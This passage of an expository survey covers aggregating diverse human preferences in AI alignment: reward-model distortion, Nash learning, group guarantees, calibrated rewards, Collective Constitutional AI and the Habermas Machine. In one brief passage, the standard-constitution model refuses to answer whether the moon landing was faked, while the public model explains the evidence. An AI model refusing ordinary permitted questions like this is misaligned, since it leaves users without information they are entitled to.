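Disagreement between annotators has a similar effect to the limit on the weights, so the limit is less artificial than it looks. If some people prefer y to z and others prefer z to y, a large gap between the two scores increases the loss whichever score is higher. Training therefore keeps the weights small, and fitting one comparison better can mean fitting another that shares those weights worse. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) contains the original proof that weighted-sum rewards can reverse a unanimous preference in this way. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry loss and most similar losses.

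Unanimity can still fail when the reward formula is more flexible. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Their polynomial example needs only three annotators, two of whom agree on everything, but the number of answers it uses grows from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. Flexibility seems to make this kind of failure harder to construct, and neither proof shows how often it happens in the large networks that developers use.

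Unanimous preferences are rare among many annotators, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model could then give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic. They show that, under certain assumptions, weighted-sum rewards respect unanimity if the compared answers differ in every direction equally often and by equal amounts. Developers could try to move their data closer to that ideal, but even then the reward may contradict a consistent majority ranking.

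### An experiment with 1,095 raters

The results so far are mostly mathematical. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on real people's ratings, varying who the raters were and how their disagreements were handled. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. On average, about three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85 percent of cases.

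Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, Black participants rated them 44 percent higher than White participants did, and conservatives rated them more than 25 percent higher than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds, not points on the rating scale. People within the same group also disagreed a great deal.

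The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on equal amounts of data from different groups. The language model GPT-4o-mini scored the results and agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher on the same measure than models trained on Black participants'.

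So the makeup of the group affects the trained model. It is less certain that one group's model is more emotionally aware than another's, because GPT-4o-mini judged them all by a single standard. Black participants and conservatives had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, so they may have been using a different standard. It would be fairer to have members of each group judge the models trained on their own group's ratings.

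The handling of disagreement made a bigger difference. The table shows how far toxicity scores fell compared with the same models before this training.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

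Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The amount of data may explain part of the result, since there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but only 1,761 answers, and raters fully agreed on only about 15 percent of cases. The amount of data is less likely to explain why averaging did so much better than majority voting, because both give at most one rating per answer. An average keeps some of the minority's view. If three raters give 1, 1 and 4, the average is 2, while the majority vote is 1. The number of points on the scale had a similar but smaller effect. Training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the researchers collapsed them to two categories.

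A less toxic model does not necessarily represent its raters better. If most of them had found a blunt answer harmless, a model faithful to their views might well have scored worse on this test. The experiment shows that handling disagreement differently changes a model's behaviour considerably, but it does not show which method is fairest.

### How strong optimisation magnifies a small lead

The last stage of training can exaggerate whatever the reward model learns. Suppose the base model gives two answers equally often, and 60 percent of annotators prefer the first. The fitted rewards then differ by log(60/40), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the first answer 60 percent of the time, matching the annotators' split. This rises to 88 percent with β = 5 and 98 percent with β = 10. A 51 to 49 split can also produce 98 percent if β is about 100.

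Ali and colleagues use "preference collapse", a term from earlier work by Xiao and others, for the extreme case in which minority preferences are disregarded. The minority's comparisons remain in the data and still affect the size of the reward gap. But when β is large, a gap of almost any size leads to nearly the same behaviour.

In the 51–49 example, strong optimisation promotes B, which is not the majority's favourite. If the base model gives A, B and C equally often, the optimal policy with β = 1 gives B 58 percent of the time, A 29 percent and C 13 percent. With β = 5, B's share is 97 percent. Training multiplies the base model's probabilities, so an answer the base model almost never gives can stay rare despite a high reward.

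Optimisation magnifies accidents of the data in the same way. In the cyclical group, B's reward is only about 0.07 higher than A's, but with β = 30 and a base model that gives the three answers equally often, the policy chooses B 88 percent of the time. Adding the paraphrase of B to the comparisons puts A ahead by about 0.10. If the base model gives the two versions of B no more often in total than it gave B before, the policy then chooses A more than 95 percent of the time.

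## Training language models without a single reward

Training with a single reward gives each answer one score, however much the annotators disagree. Developers can instead train a model directly on annotators' comparisons of answers, or use several rewards for different people. Either way, they learn what people want mainly from comparisons, and two populations can produce identical comparisons even when they would be better off with opposite answers.

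### Equal win rates, unequal welfare

Suppose each person's welfare from an answer, u, lies between 0 and 1. The person chooses y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))), where η (eta) sets how strongly choices depend on the difference in welfare. At η = 0, everyone chooses at random. At η = 4.6, a person chooses an answer with welfare 1 over an answer with welfare 0 in 99 percent of comparisons. The table uses η = 4.6 and invented welfare scores.

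| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of each of 20 people | A: 1, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 1 |
| Welfare of each of 80 people | A: 0, B: 0.11 | A: 0.11, B: 0 |
| Total welfare | A: 20, B: 8.8 | A: 8.8, B: 20 |
| Comparisons that A wins | 50% | 50% |

In population 1, the 20 choose A 99 percent of the time and the 80 choose B 62 percent of the time, so the choices split evenly overall. Population 2 is the same with A and B swapped. A developer who collects one comparison per person cannot tell the two populations apart, however many people answer. The 20 have nine times as much at stake as the 80, but their choices are only four times as far from 50 percent, because the probability levels off as it nears 100 percent. Halpern and colleagues note that such pairs of populations exist unless the probability rises linearly with the difference in welfare.

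Noisy comparisons still give more information than rankings. Neither the 51 people nor the 49 changed their ranking between the two versions of the welfare table. If they made noisy choices with η = 4.6 and their scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, A would win 32 percent of its comparisons with B in version 1 and 64 percent in version 2. Most comparisons would therefore favour the answer with the higher total welfare in both versions.

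### How much welfare a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how large this loss can be. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total welfare to the total welfare a method delivers. A method with a distortion of 2 delivers at least half the achievable welfare in every population, and often more.

They proved that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below (η/2)(1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)), even with unlimited data. This bound is about η/2 when η is large, and 2.34 when η is 4.6. The proof extends population 1 to many answers. A small minority gets welfare 1 from one special answer, and everyone else gets a little welfare from every other answer. The group sizes make every comparison an even split, so a method can find the special answer only by luck, and the chance of that becomes negligible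 with enough answers.

Reward training does worse. Without a penalty for moving away from the base model, it selects the Borda winner, and its distortion lies between about η and a multiple of η². At η = 4.6, the exact bounds are 3.1 and 5.5. Gölz and colleagues note that the same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. Another model on the list could therefore be several times more useful on average than the top-ranked one.

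When the trained model must stay close to the base model, as it usually must, the loss can grow exponentially with η. One construction by Gölz and colleagues has three answers, a, b and c. A tiny minority gets welfare 1 from b and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets 1 from c, 1/η from a and nothing from b. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which the base model almost never gives. With η = 10, a minority of one person in 2,200 is large enough for b to beat c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher reward than a. The trained model cannot move far enough from the base model to give c, so it gives b, although a has 220 times as much total welfare.

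That example relies on annotators comparing answers in very different proportions from those the base model produces. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how badly reward training can do when the proportions match. They also assume that η is the same for everyone. If η varies, a person who answers carelessly has less influence than an equally affected person who answers carefully, much as hesitant people had less influence on the Moral Machine average.

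### Lotteries that no alternative beats

One method achieves the lowest possible distortion. It builds on the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. When one answer is drawn from each of two lotteries, the margin is the percentage of people who prefer the first answer minus the percentage who prefer the second. The expected margin is the average over all possible draws. Kreweras introduced maximal lotteries, and Fishburn later developed them.

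If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the group of 40, 35 and 25, A beats B by 30 points, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20, so any fixed answer would lose to another. The maximal lottery gives A with probability 50 percent, B with 20 percent and C with 30 percent, each proportional to the margin between the other two answers. The table shows how the lottery fares against each answer.

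| Opponent | When the lottery draws A | When it draws B | When it draws C | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 × (−30) = −6 | 0.3 × 20 = +6 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 × 30 = +15 | 0 | 0.3 × (−50) = −15 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 × (−20) = −10 | 0.2 × 50 = +10 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery ties with each answer, so it also ties with every mixture of them. Always giving B, the Borda winner, would lose to A by 30 points. Picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite would lose to A by 5.5 points.

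Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this idea to language models. Developers first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. They then treat training as a game between two policies, which are rules for how a language model answers prompts. Each policy is trained to give answers that people prefer to the other's. At equilibrium, no other policy is preferred on average to the equilibrium policy. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty for departing from the base model, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery.

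The proof that this method reaches the 2.34 bound uses one inequality. At η = 4.6, the share of people who prefer one policy's answers to another's, minus one half, is at most 1.149 times the first policy's average welfare minus 0.49 times the second's. Here 1.149 is the slope of the choice curve for very small differences in welfare, and 0.49 is its average slope between a difference of 0 and a difference of 1. Suppose the first policy is the equilibrium and the second is the one with the highest welfare. The equilibrium never loses on average, so 1.149 times its welfare must be at least 0.49 times the highest welfare. The highest welfare is therefore at most 1.149/0.49, or about 2.34, times the equilibrium's. For reward training, the proof has to compare both answers with an average opponent, so it uses the inequality twice and the factor becomes 2.34², or about 5.5.

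Nash learning keeps this guarantee when the policy must stay near the base model, but the benchmark is then the best policy that is equally close to the base model. If the base model almost never gives the best answer, users may not see that answer even when the guarantee holds.

### Random answers, paraphrases and self-play

In the cyclical group, Nash learning would give different answers to people who ask the same question. This lottery is fair only before the draw, because a majority would still prefer an alternative to whichever answer came up. Nash learning also doesn't give minorities a share of the answers. If 51 percent prefer A and 49 percent prefer B, it gives A every time.

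Maximal lotteries handle exact copies well. If the cyclical group also considers a copy of B, the two versions share B's 20 percent, whereas adding a copy to a Borda count can make A the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that the effect of near-copies is less predictable. If 51 of the 100 people prefer a paraphrase to the original B, and the paraphrase does equally well against A and C, the paraphrase gets the whole 20 percent. Users would hardly notice that change. But if A beats B by 51 to 49, and two of A's supporters prefer a paraphrase of B to A, adding the paraphrase reduces A's probability from 100 percent to zero.

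Linear programming can find the maximal lottery exactly when the list of answers is short. A language model has too many possible answers for that, so developers use self-play, training the model against earlier or current versions of itself. If preferences among answers A, B and C form a cycle, training the model only to beat its latest version would not work. The best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A, so the model would keep switching between them. Averaging over many versions can solve this, and a penalty for diverging from the base model also gives the game a single equilibrium.

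Self-play also takes more work than ordinary reward training. A reward model can score a single answer, while a preference model needs an opponent's answer to compare it with, and the opponents change during training. The distortion guarantee applies to the equilibrium, so a developer who stops early or has an inaccurate preference model may not get the full benefit of the guarantee.

### Protecting groups as well as the average

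Even at the equilibrium, a group can do badly while average welfare is high. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, was an early attempt to prevent this. It sorts annotators into clusters with similar preferences and learns a reward for each cluster. It then trains a single policy to maximize the lowest of these rewards, so a small cluster counts as much as a large one.

To apply such a rule, developers have to decide which group is worst off, but comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Take the chatbot that can mention Pell Grants to students. Suppose high-income users score 10 without the mention and 9 with it, and low-income users score 5 without it and 25 with it. The lowest score is 5 without the mention and 9 with it, so the chatbot should mention the grants. Subtracting 7 from both high-income scores would not change any comparison, but the lowest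 score would then be 3 without the mention and 2 with it. Under the same rule, the chatbot should then not mention the grants.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) avoid ranking groups against each other by requiring that, for every group, no fixed lottery be much better than the policy in the average judgement of the group's members. This is possible because chatbots with user accounts have some information about each user and can answer people differently. If half of the users want only A and half want only B, every fixed lottery achieves half of the possible welfare, while a policy with access to each user's preference can satisfy everyone.

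Overlapping groups make this harder, because someone who belongs to several groups still gets only one answer. A separate policy for every combination of six groups could require 64 policies, each with little data. The method of Brodkey and colleagues needs one comparison per user and works in four steps:

1. Keep one lottery and one weight for each group, and mix the lotteries of the current user's groups according to their weights.
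2. Show the user two answers and record which one the user prefers.
3. In each of the user's groups, shift the lottery toward the winning answer. Raise the group's weight if its lottery favoured the winner over the loser more strongly than the mixture did.
4. After the last user, average the mixtures from all rounds to get the final policy.

The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. Protecting a group that makes up 1 percent of users takes about ten times as many comparisons as protecting one that makes up 10 percent.

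Brodkey and colleagues proved that with enough data, each group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. At η = 4.6, a group's best fixed lottery would give it at most 2.34 times as much welfare as the policy does. If the group's members share a favourite answer and the policy can move far enough from the base model to give that answer, the ratio approaches 1.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of ratings. In one, 3,369 people had rated four coffees, and the researchers formed six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and the researchers combined these ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents. The policies learned from one simulated comparison per respondent, and the researchers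 measured welfare using other respondents' ratings. The table shows how many times more welfare the worst-served group would have had under its best fixed lottery.

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| The same algorithm without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained lottery with equal probabilities | 1.12 | 1.74 |

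On the coffee task, the worst-served group did better with the untrained lottery than with Nash learning. The methods that learned one lottery for everyone raised average welfare but lowered the welfare of several groups. The untrained lottery did poorly on the other task partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

In these tests, the simulated comparisons always followed the ratings, with ties broken at random. This corresponds to infinite η, where the distortion theorem provides no guarantee. With η = 4, the coffee figures were similar, at 1.09 for group-based learning and 1.27 for Nash learning.

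The results support using group information when preferences differ between groups, but Brodkey and colleagues used a reserved part of the data to find such groups. A developer who picked less informative groups would gain less. The experiments also used four or six fixed options and did not train a language model. Saving thousands of versions of a large language model would be harder than averaging thousands of saved lotteries over four coffees.

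### Rewards that match the split of opinion

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), represents disagreement without identifying annotators or assigning them to groups, so developers can use its method when they may not know which groups matter. The method trains several reward functions and gives each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward functions that score the first higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

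The cyclical group needs three rewards, one for each faction's ranking, with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Together they reproduce the whole cycle of majorities.

A small set of rewards can be roughly calibrated even for a large population. If developers could copy the true preferences of k randomly chosen annotators, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 rewards, that limit is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with every percentage known. Halpern and colleagues therefore add rewards to the mixture one at a time, training each on the errors that remain.

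In their experiments, these sets of rewards had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward, and the rewards in each set differed from one another. Beating a single reward is fairly easy, because when people split 60 to 40 over a pair of answers, a single reward must rank one answer higher for everyone and so misses the true share by at least 40 percentage points.

The rewards need not correspond to actual people. If every comparison between A, B and C splits evenly, the population could be two equal camps with the rankings A-B-C and C-B-A, or two with the rankings A-C-B and B-C-A. A pair of rewards matching either case would be perfectly calibrated. The natural compromise is the option nobody ranks last, which is B in the first case and C in the second. A calibrated set therefore reproduces how opinion splits on each pair but cannot show which compromise people would accept.

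Some of the rewards might also represent views that almost everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues proved that developers can remove extreme outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the limit is loose. For example, suppose the typical error starts at 1 percentage point, and a reward counts as an outlier if its rate of disagreement with annotators exceeds five times the lowest achievable rate plus 6 percentage points. The theorem then allows the error to rise to 26 points. If even the best reward disagrees with annotators 20 percent of the time, no reward can count as an outlier under this definition.

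After training a separate policy on each reward, developers can use the policies in several ways. They can show the user a menu with an answer from every policy, which suits questions where people want to see a range of views, or combine these answers into one statement. They can let the user choose a policy, or match one to the user's stated preferences. They can also pick a policy at random according to the weights, so that a policy with a weight of 25 percent supplies about a quarter of the answers.

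In the cyclical group, random picking would use the three policies 40, 35 and 25 percent of the time, whereas the maximal lottery would use them 50, 20 and 30 percent of the time. The calibrated set is meant to reproduce people's disagreement, while the maximal lottery is meant to ensure that no alternative would beat it in a vote. Calibration applies only to how the rewards rank answers, so once training has changed the policies, the mix of answers users see may not exactly match the split of opinion.

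### A reward for each user

Personalised training uses a separate reward for each user. Few users provide enough comparisons to train a reward model from scratch, so the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey share most of the model between users. Some learn a short list of numbers for each user, like the lists that represent annotators in *Jury Learning*. Others learn a few common rewards and estimate only how much weight each user gives to each one.

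Suppose each user's reward is a weighted sum of two common rewards, one for thoroughness and one for brevity. A long answer scores 0.9 for thoroughness and 0.2 for brevity, and a short one scores 0.6 and 0.8. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 prefers the long answer, by 0.76 to 0.64, while a user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 prefers the short one, by 0.74 to 0.41. A few comparisons may be enough to estimate a user's two weights, and developers can then adapt a shared language model to that user with a small set of extra parameters. But no choice of weights can represent a concern that the common rewards leave out, such as whether an answer respects a particular religion, so people with unusual concerns are most likely to get a poor fit.

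Each user normally gets an answer fitted to their own reward, so no one's preferences have to override anyone else's. This works for choices such as the length of an explanation, but not for deciding who receives a kidney or setting a rule about online comments, where one decision affects everyone. Halpern and colleagues also mention the worry that personalised answers will reinforce what users already believe, and some researchers want to limit personalisation.

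### What a second comparison reveals

The limits on total welfare at the start of this section assume one comparison per person. Other aims run into the same problem. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a welfare of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Total welfare is the same, but a rule that multiplies people's welfare ranks the first answer higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. With one comparison per person, people split evenly between the two answers, just as they would if everyone were indifferent.

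Asking the same question twice can separate indifference from firm disagreement, but it would not distinguish the two populations with the 20 and the 80. In both, 31 percent of people would choose A twice, 31 percent would choose B twice and 38 percent would switch. Their answers would differ only when the question is asked a third time. In population 1, 24 percent would choose A all three times and 19 percent would choose B all three times, and in population 2 these figures are reversed.

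A second comparison can be more informative if it involves different answers. Chidambaram and colleagues, and Ge and colleagues, studied models in which a person's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's known features. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the whole distribution of preferences in the population. Developers could then optimize for total welfare, the product of people's welfare, or any other measure. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues obtained a similar result, under suitable conditions, when people pick the best of three answers. How long people take to choose may also show how strongly they feel.

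These gains depend on recording which answers came from the same person. Reward training and Nash learning both pool the comparisons and discard that information. Gölz and colleagues proved that their lower bound on distortion still holds for these two methods when each person answers two or more questions. A developer who collects the extra answers therefore also needs a training method that uses them.

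## Writing principles and statements a divided public can accept

The training methods described so far use people's choices between finished answers to learn what they want. Developers can also ask people to judge a text meant to represent all of them, such as a rule for a chatbot or a joint statement on immigration. The list of options is then open, because a participant or a language model can write a new text that more people accept than any already on the list. But somebody has to write, edit and select these texts, and each step can change the outcome.

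### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Constitutional AI is a method Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. A language model compares pairs of answers according to a constitution, a set of written principles, and these comparisons replace some of the human annotators' judgements. A small group of developers chose Anthropic's standard principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked members of the public to propose principles instead. Anthropic collaborated on the project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation.

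They recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, but they could not balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools. They screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and each person had to cast 30 votes before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution cannot fulfil, such as reporting illegal activity, which left 275.

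Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote. Here it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated chances that a random member of each group agrees with statement s:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. If 90 percent of A and 30 percent of B agree with one statement, and 70 percent of each group agree with another, both statements have 70 percent support overall. But multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives the first statement a score of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the second 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The score does not depend on group size, so halving the support in either group halves the score.

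To decide how many statements to include, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's standard constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. The lowest score on the list was 0.723. With two groups, a statement can reach that score only if at least 72 percent of each group agree with it, which implies more than 80 percent agreement overall. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone. The high threshold weakens this objection, but it would have been lower if participants had agreed less or the standard constitution had been longer.

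The formula also protects only the groups that the clustering finds. If 5 percent of group A reject a statement that everyone else supports, the score falls by only 5 percent, however much the statement would harm them. Such a minority depends on the sympathy of others. Disabled people seem to have had that sympathy, since the public constitution, unlike the standard one, includes a principle about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities.

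Finally, the researchers merged similar statements by hand and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Each merged principle appears once, so the constitution does not show which principles had more support or mattered more to people.

### How the publicly trained model differed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. The table shows the main results, including Elo scores from people who chatted with two models at once and picked the better response.

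| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The standard model's 22-point Elo lead in harmlessness is only just statistically significant, and means it wins about 53 percent of comparisons. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, age and race. On questions from US opinion surveys, its answers matched those of every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the standard model's did, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often. But when the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the standard model refused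 to answer. Declining to give opinions and explaining evidence are both consistent with a constitution whose principles include impartiality and respect for facts.

These differences suggest that the public's principles affected the model, but they don't measure how closely it follows them. Huang and colleagues say they have no direct test of that, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied whether a model trained this way follows a given principle in its constitution. Lower bias is also welcome whether or not the public asked for it, so it is not evidence that the model represents the public better.

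The votes showed little conflict. For the median statement, the margin between agreement and disagreement was 75 percentage points. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public input could transcend partisan divides. But general statements are easy to agree with, and the researchers acknowledge that people who share a principle may disagree about how to apply it. For example, two people who both want an unbiased chatbot may disagree about whether a particular answer on gun control is biased.

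### OpenAI's survey about concrete answers

OpenAI, whose public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, asked people about specific answers instead. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best behaviour is a matter of opinion. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their rankings.

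A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by how well they followed the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time on average, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the reasoning model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. Some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

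The average also doesn't show who disagreed. It would be 80 percent whether everyone objected to a fifth of the rankings or a fifth of the people objected to all of them. The second case would be a serious failure of representation. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the gaps into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtler concerns, such as how a chatbot should respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this method is harder to use with many more people. Neither method included asking participants whether the final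 proposals expressed what they meant.

In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is investing in collective alignment as a way of gathering public feedback.

### A language model that mediates

In both exercises, participants gave their views separately and professionals edited the result. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, gives small groups a draft that they can criticise and improve. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round has five steps:

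1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements on behalf of the group. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, given that member's opinion, and the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to choose one draft. The system repeats this step to produce several statements.
3. The members rank those statements themselves, and the Schulze method picks the winner.
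4. Each member privately criticises the winner. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, which the members rank again.
5. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The personalised reward model in the second step does the same job as the individual models in the food charity's system, but its errors matter less here because it only determines which drafts people see, and people choose among those by ranking them. An error can still do harm if it keeps the group from seeing a draft they would have liked.

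### How the Schulze method picks a statement

The Schulze method resolves majority cycles by comparing chains of head-to-head victories:

1. For each pair of statements, count how many people prefer each one. The statement with more support wins, and the strength of its victory is the number of people on its side.
2. Find the chains of victories that lead from one statement to another. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a chain from A to C. A chain is only as strong as its weakest victory.
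3. Rank X above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X.
4. Choose the statement that has no other statement ranked above it.

The table applies these steps to the cyclical group of 40, 35 and 25 people.

| Pair | Strongest chain one way | Strongest chain the other way | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B: 65 | B beats C, C beats A: 60 | A |
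| A and C | A beats B, B beats C: 65 | C beats A: 60 | A |
| B and C | B beats C: 75 | C beats A, A beats B: 60 | B |

A wins, although the Borda count would elect B. In effect, the method overrules the narrowest majority, the one for C over A.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because it keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when one language model writes all 16. If the cyclical group counted only first choices, A would win with 40 votes. But if a paraphrase of A took half of those votes, B would win with 35. Under the Schulze method, one of the two versions of A would still win.

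The method does not favour compromise, however. It always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, so in the group of 51 and 49 it picks A, which 49 people rank last. Any protection for the minority must come from the drafts, the critiques, or the majority's willingness to accept a balanced statement.

### Preferences, agreement and minority views

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and training one member of each to write the group statement, with a generous bonus for winning. The other members preferred the Habermas Machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. Its statements averaged 126 words against the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters also found them clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority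 view or summarising the opinions fairly. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show how the system compares with experienced mediators.

The critiques helped. In three other sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. People might like a text more just because they worked on it, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people. All of them wrote critiques, and they ranked the statements that took the critiques into account above those that did not.

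Deliberation also brought opinions closer together. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on the two sides of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. This score rose by about 8 points on average. In the first set of groups, the share of discussions in which everyone was on the same side grew from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement did not change in a separate experiment in which 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions. But opinions converged about as much when a human mediator's statement had won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything specific to the AI.

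The researchers also measured how much weight the statements gave to minorities. They used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a line between the two sides of the question. If the minority's opinions are at 0 and the majority's at 1, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29, which is proportional for a minority of 29 percent. Minorities averaged 29 percent, and the first statements gave them a weight of 0.29. The revised statements gave them 0.36.

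Participants themselves tended to move toward the majority. In discussions that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of cases and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. So the minority gained influence over the text while losing some of its supporters. Those supporters may have heard a good argument, or they may have given way once the statement acknowledged their concerns. The measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

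Bakker and colleagues tested more directly whether each person's contribution matters, using an earlier system they built in 2022. Its reward models predicted how much each group member would like a statement, and a welfare function combined the predictions into one score. In one experiment, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out when generating the statement. Those members were more likely to disagree with the result, which suggests that the statements depended on what the group had written and were not just platitudes anyone would accept.

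Tessler and colleagues repeated their study with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, who met online for three weekly sessions. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them there was some evidence that opinion moved in a consistent direction. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, but views on Brexit did not move. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one had no expert testimony. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists as one of the system's limits that it looks for common ground among people who are already informed and does not inform them. A group that shares a factual mistake could therefore produce a popular statement that repeats it.

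### A slate that represents each large group

When people disagree deeply, one statement may not be enough to represent them. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that produces a slate of k statements, each representing an equal share of the n participants. The method uses a language model to predict how a person would rate any statement, and to write a statement that a group of a given size would rate as highly as possible.

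They call their guarantee balanced justified representation. It requires a way of assigning each person to one statement on the slate, with n/k people (rounded up or down) assigned to each statement. If everyone in a group of at least n/k people would rate the same statement at θ or higher, whether or not that statement is on the slate, then at least one of them must be assigned to a statement they rate at θ or higher.

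Suppose nine people want a slate of three statements about whether a chatbot should answer medical questions. For simplicity, only three statements are possible. The table gives their ratings of these statements from 0 to 6.

| | "Answer freely" | "Refer to a doctor" | "Answer, but explain the risks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of five people | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Each of three people | 1 | 6 | 3 |
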